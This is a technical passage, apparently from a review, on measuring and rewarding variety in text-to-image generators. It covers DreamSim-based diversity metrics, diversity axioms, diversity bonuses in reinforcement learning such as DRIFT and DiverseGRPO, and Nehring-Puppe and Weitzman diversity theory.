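When two groups are the same size, their pairwise distances can be sorted from smallest to largest and compared position by position. If every distance in the first group's list is at least as large as its counterpart in the second's, the first group's average is at least as high on any scale that preserves order. The two-kind and four-kind sets fail this test because the two-kind set has more zeros but also larger top distances. A comparison between a generator whose images have all moved towards one style and the original should usually pass. Reporting the sorted distances along with the average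 would let readers check whether a comparison passes.

Even with the scale fixed, the choice of formula can change how sets rank by diversity. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, using the same similarity function and 2,500 molecules for each program. A hidden Markov model was among the most diverse by average distance but the least diverse by the Vendi score. Its molecules were quite different on average, but they included clusters of exact or near copies.

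Liu and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with several methods, and their results show a similar disagreement. The first two trained methods in the table include explicit steps to preserve diversity during training, Nabla-GFlowNet is designed to sample images in proportion to their reward, and the last is GRPO with the usual penalty. The table's DreamSim figures are again half those in the paper.

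| Generator | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.374 | 1.00 | 79.0 |
| GARDO | 0.228 | 0.267 | 42.1 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.225 | 0.274 | 41.4 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.209 | 0.296 | 44.2 |
| GRPO with penalty | 0.208 | 0.295 | 43.7 |

Training greatly reduced variety by every measure, but among the trained generators, the two with the highest DreamSim diversity have the lowest recall and Vendi scores. This test is less clean than the one on molecules, because the paper doesn't name the embedding behind the Vendi scores. Some of those scores also exceed 40, although there were only 40 images per prompt, so the calculation must have pooled images from different prompts, and differences between prompts could have raised the scores. Still, a large fall in DreamSim diversity looks like safer evidence than a small difference between trained generators.

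Su and colleagues tested more systematically whether diversity measures put datasets in the right order. They applied 21 measures to simulated data and sentences from Wikipedia, using sequences of five datasets in which only one of variety, balance or disparity increased. The average distance did well on the simulated data, but its correlation with the correct order fell by about half on the sentences. Several measures did better, including the Vendi score, and the researchers advise against using the average distance.

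Their result may understate how well the average distance measures variety in groups of images. Each dataset had 10,000 items of between 10 and 50 kinds, a range in which the average barely responds to variety. Going from 40 kinds to 50 raises 1 − 1/k only from 0.975 to 0.98, and small chance differences in the other distances can easily hide that increase. A group of 24 images may contain only a few kinds, and going from two to four raises the same factor from 0.5 to 0.75. How well the average did on the sentences also depended on the embedding model, so results for one embedding may not carry over to DreamSim.

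### What the axioms settle

Mironov and Prokhorenkova approached the problem from the other direction, by asking which properties any measure should have. For sets of a fixed size, they propose three axioms:

- Monotonicity: if some distances grow and none shrink, diversity rises.
- Uniqueness: replacing a copy with an item unlike all the others in the set raises diversity.
- Continuity: diversity has no sudden jumps as distances change.

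None of the 14 existing measures examined satisfies all three properties. Average pairwise distance, for example, fails uniqueness. For 16 points in a unit square, the average is highest, at 0.91, when four points are stacked on each corner. An even grid averages only 0.71.

The same thing happens with cosine distances. Suppose a set contains two copies each of two pictures whose cosine similarity is 0.2. The average distance over its six pairs is 0.53. If one copy is replaced with a new picture whose embedding lies halfway between the two, the set has three different pictures instead of two, but the average distance falls to 0.38 and the Vendi score falls from 1.96 to 1.78.

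The Vendi score also fails monotonicity. Suppose two pictures each have a similarity of 0.8 to a third, and 0.3 to each other. Raising that 0.3 to 0.4 makes the pictures more alike, but the score rises from 1.75 to 1.79. #Circles fails all three axioms.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova did construct two measures that satisfy all of them. Both are NP-hard to compute, so no known method is fast for large sets in the worst case. This matters less for a group of 24 images, which has only about 17 million subsets to check.

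The larger difficulty is that the axioms don't settle how to trade variety against disparity. One of the two measures finds, for each size k from two upwards, the k images whose pairwise distances have the largest product, and adds up these products. A set of four images with two kinds scores 0.80, because any three images include a copy and so have a product of zero. A set with four kinds scores 0.5 + 0.5³ + 0.5⁶ = 0.64. Mironov and Prokhorenkova also give a variant that satisfies the same axioms but replaces each product with the geometric mean of its distances. Under this variant, the four kinds score 1.5 and the two kinds still score 0.80. *An axiomatic approach to diversity* (2011) found a related problem, that measures could satisfy its first four axioms and still give counter-intuitive results, and added a fifth.

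The axioms are also open to dispute. Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that, under uniqueness and continuity, the score can't depend on which items the copies duplicate. A group with 23 identical daylight portraits and one by lamplight must then score the same as a group with twelve of each. This suits their view of diversity as coverage, and a chemist looking for new molecules may need only one example of each molecule. But it means the score can't reflect balance in such groups, and Su and colleagues count balance as part of diversity. Balance matters to someone who asks an image generator for four pictures. If the generator makes the two kinds in a ratio of 23 to one, all four will be daylight portraits 84% of the time. If it makes them equally often, all four will be of the same kind only 12.5% of the time.

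## The distance as a reward in reinforcement learning

Researchers can make the distance part of the reward, so that training pushes the generator towards variety. This changes the generator itself, unlike QDHF, which used DreamSim to guide a search, and the diversity formulas, which measure images after training. GRPO needs one reward for each image, but diversity is a property of a group, so a method has to specify how much credit each image gets for the group's variety. There are several ways to do this.

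### Likeness to a target

This difficulty disappears when training has a target picture. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, trained models to rewrite a picture as vector graphics, which is code that draws shapes such as circles and polygons. The model wrote 64 programs for each picture, and a renderer turned each program into an image. The reward combined the image's DreamSim distance from the original with a pixel-by-pixel comparison and a penalty for long code. (The paper gives the DreamSim term as 1 − 2 × similarity, which would reward the worst drawings, so the quantity must really be a distance.)

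DreamSim suits this job well. The original is the reference and the drawings are the candidates, so ranking them by distance is very close to what DreamSim's raters did. The user also wants likeness, so 64 identical perfect drawings would be ideal. The pixel comparison gives some protection, because a drawing that DreamSim wrongly rated as similar to the original would probably lose points on pixels. Rodriguez and colleagues had no original to compare with when they trained a model to draw from text, so they used CLIP to compare the drawing with the prompt.

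A diversity reward uses the same distance with the opposite sign, so a picture's reward increases with its distance from the others in the group. No picture in the group is the reference, and a larger distance is desirable only if the picture is also good.

### A bonus for rare clusters

DiverseGRPO, which Liu and colleagues published in December 2025, starts from the DreamSim distance d between every two images for a prompt. It converts each distance into a link strength, exp(−d²/2σ²), which falls quickly once d exceeds the chosen width σ. Spectral clustering then looks for groups of images with strong links inside and weak links between them. If a prompt has N images, each member of a cluster of size n gets

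bonus = √(N/n).

Suppose a group contains 12 portraits, and the clustering separates nine by daylight, two by lamplight and one at dusk. The bonuses per portrait are √(12/9) = 1.15, √(12/2) = 2.45 and √12 = 3.46, respectively. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which is 1.56 for the bonus, so the bonus counts against the daylight portraits and in favour of the other three. Without the square root, the dusk portrait's bonus would be nine times that of a daylight portrait instead of three times. For three clusters, the average bonus peaks at 1.73 when each has four images, so the bonus favours clusters of equal size.

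The formula uses only cluster sizes, so it largely avoids the question of whether a distance of 0.4 means twice as much difference as 0.2. But the last step of the clustering always returns the number of clusters the researchers ask for. It will split even twelve nearly identical images, so an image that differs only trivially can receive the bonus for a rare cluster.

The scale of the bonus also matters. DiverseGRPO multiplies the bonus by 0.7 and adds it to the quality score, which puts the dusk portrait 1.62 ahead of a daylight one. The average PickScores in the paper are only about 0.88, so unless the researchers rescaled the scores before adding them, cluster size would almost entirely determine which images get the higher reward.

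On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, DreamSim diversity was 0.128 after ordinary GRPO training and 0.152 after DiverseGRPO, a gain of 19%. The average PickScore hardly changed (0.881 and 0.884). The diversity gain was 14% when the generator was Flux instead, and 14% when the reward model was HPSv3 instead.

Liu and colleagues found that the first third of the denoising steps accounts for about 66% of the change in variety. So in addition to adding the bonus, they held the generator close to the original during the early steps and let it move freely later. This constraint raised variety without the bonus, and adding the bonus raised it further. The comparison run had no penalty for moving away from the original, which made it easier to beat.

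### A bonus for distance from the group

DRIFT, the method in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, needs no clusters. Liu and colleagues, a different team from DiverseGRPO's, give each image a bonus equal to its average squared DreamSim distance from the rest of its group:

d(xᵢ) = (1/(G − 1)) · Σ over j ≠ i of ‖z(xᵢ) − z(xⱼ)‖².

Here G is the size of the group and z is the DreamSim embedding. To avoid problems of scale, they compute separate advantages for the quality score and the bonus, each with its own mean and standard deviation, and then add them:

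advantage = quality advantage + λ · diversity advantage,

with λ at 0.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, diversity was 0.748 before reinforcement learning, 0.380 after plain GRPO and 0.570 after DRIFT, so DRIFT avoided about half of the loss. These are squared distances, and the cosine distances are half as large. DRIFT also reached a higher reward than plain GRPO, 0.919 against 0.593 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DRIFT avoided about a third of the loss and ended with a diversity of 0.469.

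DRIFT also tested DiverseGRPO on that second generator and measured 0.440, 17% above plain GRPO and close to the 19% that DiverseGRPO reported. The usual penalty preserved little variety in these experiments, perhaps because β was only 0.001, a tenth of the value that Flow-GRPO uses with PickScore.

Besides the bonus, DRIFT adds noise to the prompt's embedding during training. It also generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half that lie closest together in DreamSim's space. Although this discards the most unusual images, Liu and colleagues argue that it helps preserve variety because the remaining half contains fewer images with extreme rewards, which narrow the generator's output fastest. In a test that generated 16 candidates per prompt both with and without this selection, the selection raised diversity from 0.468 to 0.582, so the bonus doesn't account for all of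 DRIFT's results.

### The theorem about the best policy

Adding a bonus to a reward can change which behaviour is best. Liu and colleagues present a theorem that theirs does not, so that every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it. The theorem relies on a technique called potential-based reward shaping. At each denoising step, the generator gets

γ · d(next image) − d(current image),

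where γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Over the T steps from pure noise x_T to the finished picture x₀, each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, leaving

total bonus = γᵀ · d(x₀) − d(x_T).

Reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if this total doesn't depend on what the generator does. In a process that stops, that requires d to have the same value at every possible stopping point, usually zero. The total would then be −d(x_T), which is fixed before the generator takes its first step. DRIFT instead sets d to zero for the starting noise, which leaves a total of γᵀ · d(x₀) that depends on the finished picture.

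A small example refutes the theorem. Let γ be 1 and λ be 0.5. One picture has quality 0.80 and diversity 0.2, and another has quality 0.78 and diversity 0.6. The first is better without the bonus, but the bonus raises its score only to 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90, while the second rises to 0.78 + 0.30 = 1.08.

The proof fails for the final action. It uses an equation in which the value of an action includes the value of everything that follows. For earlier actions, the shaped value of what follows is lower by λ · d(next image), which cancels the added reward. Nothing follows the finished picture, so its future value is zero and the added reward remains. The proof omits the condition that d must be zero for the finished picture.

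A second gap is that the proof treats d as a fixed property of one image, whereas in training an image's d depends on the rest of the group and therefore on the policy.

DRIFT benefits from the fact that the theorem does not apply to its bonus. If no penalty applies and one picture scores highest, the best policy under the original reward is to produce that picture every time. A bonus that preserved this optimum could only change how quickly training reached it. DRIFT's bonus can keep the optimal policy varied because it changes which policy is optimal, so someone has to choose λ to balance quality against variety.

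### Deriving the bonus from diversity

Passaro and colleagues' method, Distributional Functional Rewards (October 2026), makes the trade-off explicit. Passaro and colleagues add DreamSim diversity to the training objective and then derive the reward that each image should get. Let m be the mean embedding of the generator's images for a prompt, so that diversity is 1 − ‖m‖². If a small share ε of the output shifts to one image x, the mean becomes m + ε(z(x) − m). Ignoring terms in ε², the change in diversity is

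2ε · [(1 − z(x)·m) − (1 − ‖m‖²)].

The first term in the brackets is the average DreamSim distance of x from the generator's images. The second is the current diversity, which is the average distance over all pairs of images. Making x more common therefore raises diversity if x is farther from the rest than average, and lowers it if x is closer. The reward for x should be just its average distance from the other images, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean reward.

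Apart from a factor of two, this is DRIFT's bonus before clipping and standardising, as Passaro and colleagues point out. The best generator keeps the exponential form it has without a bonus, but the bonus joins the reward:

p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp((r(x) + λ · average distance of x from images drawn from p*)/β).

Since p* appears on both sides, the formula describes a balance. In the earlier example of daylight and lamplight portraits, the reward gap is 0.02 and β = 0.01, so without a bonus, daylight portraits make up 88% of the output. If the two kinds are 0.4 apart and λ is 0.5, then at 88% daylight, a lamplight portrait gets a bonus of 0.176 and a daylight one gets 0.024. The difference is larger than the reward gap, so lamplight portraits become more common until the output is about 55% daylight and 45% lamplight.

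The bonus also corrects imbalances that the usual penalty preserves. If the original generator made nine daylight portraits for every lamplight one and both kinds earned equal reward, the same settings would again produce about 55% daylight portraits and 45% lamplight ones.

Passaro and colleagues tested the method on a faster relative of GRPO called RAM. They compared models at the first checkpoint that reached a given reward, so that a method wouldn't look more varied just because it had learned less. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text correctly, DreamSim diversity at a reward of 0.96 was 0.224 with the bonus, 17% higher than the 0.192 for the most varied RAM setting. The original generator scored 0.258. Reaching that reward took about 1% longer with the bonus. On a set of general prompts, the model with the bonus scored 0.281, slightly above the original generator's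 0.274.

The bonus increased variety but barely changed how far the generator drifted from the original. The researchers measured drift with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of embeddings, and found 136 with the bonus and 137 without. The bonus only pushes images apart, without restricting where they move. Another version of the method rewards an image for its distance from the generator's current outputs and penalizes it for its distance from the original generator's outputs. This reduced drift to 125, but diversity was only 0.197. This version measures distance in the generator's own internal representation instead of using DreamSim.

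### Which picture earns most?

DRIFT and DiverseGRPO can give the largest bonus to different pictures. In the group of 12 portraits, suppose daylight and lamplight portraits are 0.5 apart, the dusk portrait is 0.2 from both, and portraits of the same kind are identical. The average distance from the rest of the group is then 0.11 for a daylight portrait, 0.43 for a lamplight portrait and 0.20 for the dusk portrait.

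Two other methods help show the range of choices, although neither uses DreamSim. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the distance from each image to the nearest other image in its group, computed from DINOv3 embeddings. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides each image's reward by a measure of crowding that counts the image itself and those near it.

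| Portrait | DiverseGRPO: bonus | DRIFT: average distance | GARDO: nearest distance | Density scaling: reward divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight (nine) | 1.15 | 0.11 | 0 | 9 |
| Lamplight (two) | 2.45 | 0.43 | 0 | 2 |
| Dusk (one) | 3.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |

(The DRIFT column uses cosine distances, and the last column assumes a narrow neighbourhood.)

Average distance gives the lamplight portraits a high reward because they are far from the large daylight cluster. The dusk portrait is the only one of its kind, but it gets a lower reward because it lies between the other two kinds. The formula for diversity can give a few kinds far apart a higher score than more kinds spread evenly. Such a score is merely misleading when the formula is used to measure variety, but using it as a reward pushes the generator away from intermediate pictures. The other three rules treat the dusk portrait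 most favourably, though DiverseGRPO does so only if its clustering separates dusk from the rest.

Density scaling is meant to make a model produce each kind of output in proportion to its reward. Shekhawat and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with four equally good destinations. A policy trained with plain GRPO always went to the same one, while a policy trained with their method went to each 24 to 26% of the time. In their image experiments, they trained a language model to rewrite prompts and left the image generator unchanged.

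### When the score and the quality part

Each of these bonuses is a stand-in, so training can over-optimise it. He et al. demonstrate over-optimisation with an ordinary reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps to render text correctly, then scored the images with other models, including HPSv3 and ImageReward, which predict human preferences. They measured diversity as the average cosine distance between images, multiplied by 100.

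| Training | Text score | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO without penalty | 0.93 | 0.61 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| GARDO without diversity factor | 0.91 | 0.87 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

Plain GRPO greatly improved the text, but the images became less varied and scored lower on both preference models, ImageReward and HPSv3. They also had blurred backgrounds and visible artefacts. GARDO reduces the problem by applying the penalty to only about a tenth of the images, those that rank much higher under the trained reward than under two other reward models. ImageReward is one of those two models, so HPSv3 is the fairer test. Adding the diversity factor raised both the variety and the HPSv3 score, so a diversity reward doesn't have to reduce quality.

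A diversity bonus can also cause over-optimisation. DRIFT warns that noisy or malformed pictures may look very different from the others and earn a large bonus. Suppose that 1% of the original generator's pictures have a flaw that the reward model misses, and that these pictures are at a distance of 0.4 from the rest. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.01, the balance formula for two kinds of image implies that the best generator would make flawed pictures about 40% of the time. To keep them at 1%, the reward model would have to score them almost 0.2 lower, which is ten times the gap in the portrait example. The effect would be weaker if the good pictures in a group also differed from one another, because they would earn a bonus for that too.

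As a remedy, DRIFT clips the bonus at 1. For embeddings of length one, the bonus therefore stops increasing once an image's average cosine distance from the others reaches 0.5. Liu and colleagues found that if the cap is too low, most images reach it early in training, so the bonus no longer distinguishes between them and variety falls quickly.

The cap is weaker than it looks because standardising comes after clipping. If 23 images in a group of 24 earn the same bonus and one earns more, that image's diversity advantage is √23, or about 4.8, however large the difference is. Clipping its bonus from 1.4 to 1.0 doesn't change that advantage. With λ at 0.6, the image gains 2.9, enough to outweigh a quality score two standard deviations below the group's mean. The cap has more effect when bonuses vary more within the group.

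DRIFT's selection step may protect it better. The step keeps the half of the candidates that lie closest together, so it usually discards both malformed pictures and rare good ones before they can receive a bonus.

GARDO multiplies an image's advantage by the distance to its nearest neighbour only if the advantage is positive, so an image that scores below the group's average gains nothing from being unusual. He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the credit for varied images, but the distances are mostly well below 1, so the multiplication usually shrinks the credit. A good image with a close neighbour gets very little credit, while bad images keep their full negative advantage. GARDO also relies on the reward model to detect flaws, so an image with a flaw that the model misses can still earn credit for being unusual.

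The invisible changes that fool DreamSim are a smaller worry here, because all three DreamSim methods use the distance only as a score.

### Training and testing with the same network

DiverseGRPO and DRIFT both train on DreamSim distances and use DreamSim diversity as a main measure of success. Training could therefore raise the measured diversity by producing images that DreamSim scores as more different than they look to people. To address this, DRIFT also reports three other measures. The table shows its results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, and the last column gives the share of plain GRPO's diversity loss that DRIFT avoided.

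| Measure | Before training | Plain GRPO | GRPO with penalty | DRIFT | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim diversity | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.415 | 0.570 | 52% |
| CLIP diversity | 0.268 | 0.111 | 0.110 | 0.143 | 20% |
| Vendi score | 79.0 | 36.9 | 43.7 | 44.9 | 19% |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.199 | 0.295 | 0.297 | 12% |

DRIFT was more diverse than plain GRPO by all four measures, so the gain isn't just an artefact of DreamSim. But the gain over GRPO with the penalty was largest by DreamSim, at 37%, compared with 30% by CLIP, 3% by the Vendi score and about 1% by recall. The CLIP result isn't fully independent of DreamSim, since CLIP is part of it. In DRIFT's favour, its reward was much higher than that of either GRPO version, and a higher reward normally comes with less variety.

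In this setting, Liu and colleagues report average gains over the competing training methods of 36% on DreamSim, 25% on CLIP, 17% on recall and 9% on the Vendi score. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, recall had by far the largest gain, at 81%, compared with 14.5% for DreamSim. The recall gain was small in absolute terms. The competing methods scored between 0.07 and 0.14 and DRIFT scored 0.17, so all of them missed most of what the original generator could make.

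DiverseGRPO also improved on measures that don't use DreamSim. The Fréchet distance between its images and the original generator's was 43.1, compared with 56.2 for plain GRPO. This is good evidence that it stayed closer to the original generator, but the early-step constraint is designed to keep it close. A generator can also stay close to the original without producing more varied images.

Passaro and colleagues set a stricter rule by not counting a method's results as wins or losses when they are measured with the encoder it trained on or a closely related one. Their DreamSim bonus uses the version of the network built on DINO, so they exclude that version and the drift measure based on DINOv2. The 17% gain was measured with the version built on OpenCLIP, which was not used in training.

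This rule addresses the quirks of a particular encoder, but not flaws in the human data. Fu and colleagues tuned both versions on the same NIGHTS triplets. If the people making those quick judgments gave too little weight to some kind of difference, both versions could share that blind spot, and a gain on one would be poor evidence that the blind spot is absent. Fresh human judgments of the trained generators' images would be a better check, but the main results for all three DreamSim methods come from automatic measures.

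## The variety people value and what a perceptual distance registers of it

Viewers could judge whether the trained generators' pictures look varied, but not whether that variety is useful. The kind of variety people want depends on why they want it. Take two sets of sixteen portraits for the prompt "a doctor". The rooms set has one portrait for each combination of four poses and four rooms, all showing similar-looking men of about fifty. The people set keeps to one pose and one room, and has one portrait for each combination of gender (man or woman), age (younger or older) and four skin tones.

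DreamSim would probably score the rooms set higher because it is sensitive to layout, and its training triplets often differed in pose and viewpoint but included very few faces. In the people set, the desk, white coat and body position are the same in every picture, and the face fills only a small part of each.

### Four reasons for wanting variety

Someone who needs a single good picture wants variety because it gives more chances of getting one. Suppose picture quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of sixteen independent pictures will then be about 1.8 points above average. If the pictures tend to share strengths and flaws, so that their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the best will be only about 0.9 points above average. Raising very low DreamSim distances between the pictures should therefore help. Beyond that, more variety helps only if the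 pictures differ in whatever causes the failures. If a generator draws hands badly, new poses may help because some of them hide the hands, but if it always draws a stethoscope wrongly, changing the room behind it won't help.

A clinic that wants to please many patients instead needs a set of pictures that varies in whatever patients disagree about, because each patient cares only about the picture they like best. If some prefer a warm expression and others a serious one, a small change around the mouth matters more than a different room. DreamSim distance should rise with this variety when tastes differ over colour or composition, but it may hardly change when they differ over expressions.

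For fair depiction, the people set is clearly better. The distance should rise with differences between the people, and ideally not with a change of room. A higher average distance isn't always fairer, because with two kinds of picture the average is highest when each makes up half of the set, even if the fair proportion is different.

People also want surprise and new ideas, which depend on what they have already seen. Sixteen clichés can be very different from one another. In *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Haviv, Sarfaty and colleagues (2024) measure the originality of one image without comparing it with others in a set. They train artificial words, called tokens, to make Stable Diffusion reproduce the image, and count how many it takes. Van Gogh's "Starry Night" needs only one, while more original images need more. They use DreamSim only to check how closely the reproductions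 match the image. A higher DreamSim distance between the sixteen doctors would not show that any of them was original.

### Adding up attributes

The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe developed a theory that makes these differences explicit. Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, define the diversity of a set as the total value of the attributes found in it. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, a later handbook chapter, write this as

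v(S) = Σ λ_A, over every attribute A that at least one member of S has.

The weight λ_A is the nonnegative value of having attribute A in the set. Each attribute counts once, so if one portrait already shows a hospital ward, a second one that does adds no value for that attribute.

The rooms set has four poses, four rooms, one gender, one age group and one skin tone. That makes eight attributes of the setting and three of the people. The people set has two attributes of the setting and eight of the people.

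| Who chooses the weights | Weight of each setting attribute | Weight of each people attribute | Rooms set | People set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who values all attributes equally | 1 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| An art director looking for a composition | 1 | 0.2 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| A hospital recruiting doctors | 0.2 | 1 | 4.6 | 8.4 |

The formula is the same in every row, so the different rankings come entirely from the weights. The right weights depend on what the pictures are for, so looking at the pictures can't tell us whether the art director's or the hospital's are right.

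Nehring and Puppe note that their framework can also express option value, the value of keeping choices open. If each patient at the clinic wants one particular attribute, and λ_A is the share who want A, then v(S) is the share who will find a picture that suits them. The weights can therefore represent differing tastes as well as one buyer's priorities.

Since no weight is negative, adding a picture can never lower the value of a set. This is a sensible rule for diversity, but people also want other things from a set of pictures. For example, the viewers who preferred the less varied pictures of an astronaut may have wanted a closer focus on the prompt, and the formula has no term for that.

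### When pairwise distances are enough

Nehring and Puppe derive a distance from the same weights:

d(x, y) = v({x, y}) − v({y}).

The distance of x from y is the value x adds to a set that contains only y, so it equals the total weight of the attributes that x has and y lacks. If all single pictures have the same value, the distance is the same in both directions.

These distances are sometimes enough to calculate the diversity of a larger set. They are enough, for example, when the attributes form a hierarchy, meaning that any two are either nested or have no members in common. Biological groups work this way, since every mammal is a vertebrate. In a hierarchy, adding an item to the set increases the set's diversity by exactly the item's distance from the nearest existing one.

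Another case is a line, where the objects can be ordered so that any attribute shared by two of them also belongs to everything in between. Portraits that differ only in the doctor's age could form a line. The diversity of the set is then the value of the first portrait plus the distances between neighbours. Nehring and Puppe (2003), in *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies*, show that if the distance depends only on the age gap, each extra year must add no more to it than the one before. If the distance is the square root of the gap, for example, even spacing gives more diversity, since the distances add up to 8.9 for doctors aged 30, 50 and 70 but 8.2 for doctors aged 30, 35 and 70.

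The general condition, called acyclicity, rules out any three pictures in which each pair shares an attribute that the third lacks, as well as longer cycles of the same kind. Nehring and Puppe report that, apart from a technical requirement, acyclicity holds exactly when pairwise distances and the values of single objects determine diversity and larger distances never reduce it.

Portraits break this condition easily. Consider three male doctors:

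- a younger man seated in an office
- an older man seated in a ward
- a younger man standing in a ward

Of the three portraits, the first two show seated subjects, the last two show subjects in a ward, and the first and third show younger subjects. Each pair shares an attribute that the remaining portrait lacks.

A fourth portrait could show either a younger woman seated in a ward or an older man standing in an office. With either choice, every pair in the set differs in exactly two of the four traits (pose, gender, room and age), so every distance is 2 if all eight attributes have a weight of 1. But the set with the woman contains all eight attributes, while the all-male set has only seven. This example translates into portraits a counterexample that Nehring and Puppe give as points on a four-dimensional cube.

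Any formula that uses only pairwise distances, such as the average distance or the Vendi score, must give these two sets the same score. Measuring the distances better wouldn't help, because they are already exactly right. Goodman showed with his coloured discs that pairwise likeness can miss a property of a whole set, and here it misses whether the set includes any women.

In this theory, the average distance is still exactly the value that a second picture adds, on average, when someone draws two pictures at random. By the definition of d, the value of two pictures is the value of one plus the distance from it to the other. The expected value of the two is therefore the average value of one picture plus the average distance.

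The sixteen doctors show how much this can matter. With every weight at 1, each portrait has five attributes, and the expected value depends on how many portraits someone sees.

| Portraits seen | Rooms set | People set |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.60 | 6.87 |
| 4 | 8.82 | 8.76 |
| 16 | 11 | 10 |

The average distance favours the people set, which is right for someone who sees two portraits. Someone who sees all sixteen gets more variety from the rooms set, even with the same weights, because the people set has two traits with only two possible values each, and a few pictures usually show both values.

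Nehring and Puppe also extend the theory to repeated random draws, which fits an image generator well. If a share q_A of the output has attribute A, the expected value of k pictures is

Σ λ_A · (1 − (1 − q_A)ᵏ).

If a generator makes one doctor in ten a woman, someone who asks for four pictures of a doctor has a 34% chance of seeing at least one woman, and someone who asks for sixteen has an 81% chance. Rare attributes therefore matter less to people who ask for fewer pictures, so the number of pictures people request is a practical basis for deciding how much balance should count.

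### Weitzman's case for distances

The economist Martin Weitzman defended the opposite starting point. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, builds the diversity of a collection from the distances between pairs of objects, and Weitzman (1993), in *What to Preserve*, applies the method to the world's fifteen species of crane. The rule is

V(S) = the largest value, over all members i of S, of [V(S without i) + the distance from i to its nearest relative in the rest of S].

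Weitzman's measure gives every set of one object the same starting value. Adding an exact copy doesn't change the value, because the copy's distance to the nearest object already in the set is zero. In the earlier example, the two kinds 0.8 apart score 0.8 above the starting value, and the four kinds 0.5 apart score 1.5 above it. The measure therefore doesn't favor a few widely separated kinds the way the average distance does.

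For species, this total equals the combined length of the branches of their family tree. Using it to set conservation priorities can favor a species that is in less danger. Weitzman put the whooping crane's chance of dying out in the wild within 50 years at 35%, compared with 6% for the grey crowned crane. But a small improvement in the grey crowned crane's chances would add about three times as much expected diversity as the same improvement in the whooping crane's. This is because the whooping crane has several close relatives, while the grey crowned crane has only one, which is itself endangered.

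Weitzman mainly argues that diversity extends dissimilarity from two objects to many, so anyone who can't say how different two objects are has little hope of measuring the diversity of a collection. Critics of his genetic distances should therefore suggest better ones. He also keeps diversity separate from direct benefits, such as the beauty of a crane, which one can add to the total afterwards. Training with a quality reward and a diversity bonus likewise measures the two separately and adds them.

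In the doctors example, the strongest reply to the complaint that DreamSim measures the wrong things is that it can be replaced. If the differences between people matter, developers can use a distance that measures them without changing the rest of the method.

The reply is good, but someone still has to choose the weights. In Nehring and Puppe's theory, a distance is a sum of attribute weights, so choosing a distance for comparing people means deciding how much gender, age and skin tone count. Using DreamSim for every purpose applies the same weights to the art director and the hospital.

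A better distance can't remove the problem of rings either. Weitzman's rule gives both sets of four doctors the same score, 6 above the starting value. Nehring and Puppe point out that the simplest version of the rule, in which each new object adds its distance from the nearest existing one, gives a consistent total only if the two largest distances among any three objects are equal. They object that under the general version, an object can add more diversity to a set than to one of its subsets.

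Even distances from a real family tree pass the equality test only roughly. In Weitzman's table, the two crowned cranes are 86 units apart, and their distances from the demoiselle crane are 417 and 382 rather than equal. Picture embeddings don't come from a family tree, so there is little reason to expect their distances to pass.

### How well automatic measures match people's ratings

People judge which of two sets of pictures is more varied much more reliably when they know what kind of variety to look for. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025), using sets whose attributes they controlled. One set might show roses in eight colours, another eight kinds of red flower, and a third eight kinds of flower in eight colours. If the attribute is colour, the first and third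 sets should count as equally diverse and the second as less diverse.

| Instructions | Match with the intended answer, sets of 4 | Sets of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute not named | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Attribute named | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Attribute named, and raters count its values first | not given in the text | 77.9% |

The researchers describe the results as chance level when no attribute was named. They had colour in mind but didn't tell the raters, and a rater who finds eight kinds of red flower more varied than eight roses has made no mistake. The results show that "which set is more diverse?" can be a different question for different people, not that people are bad at judging diversity.

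For the main study, the researchers chose 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as apples and their colour. Raters compared sets of eight pictures from five generators, with five raters for each comparison. Twenty people provided 24,591 ratings, including pilot runs. Their agreement was high when the attribute was named and the counting step was included, with a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

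Albuquerque and colleagues then computed Vendi scores from several kinds of embedding and checked how often the higher-scoring set was the one people had called more diverse. They left out ties, so guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was about 65% overall. It rose to only about 80% on the quarter of comparisons in which raters counted at least five more values of the attribute in one set than in the other, a very large difference for sets of eight pictures.

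The test didn't include DreamSim, but it did include CLIP, which is part of DreamSim, and DINOv2, the successor to another part. The embeddings are only partly responsible for the low scores, because a Vendi score reflects every difference an embedding captures, while the raters were judging one attribute. The researchers tried to focus some embeddings by adding a question about the attribute, but this didn't consistently help more than adding an irrelevant question, "Where is the Eiffel Tower?"

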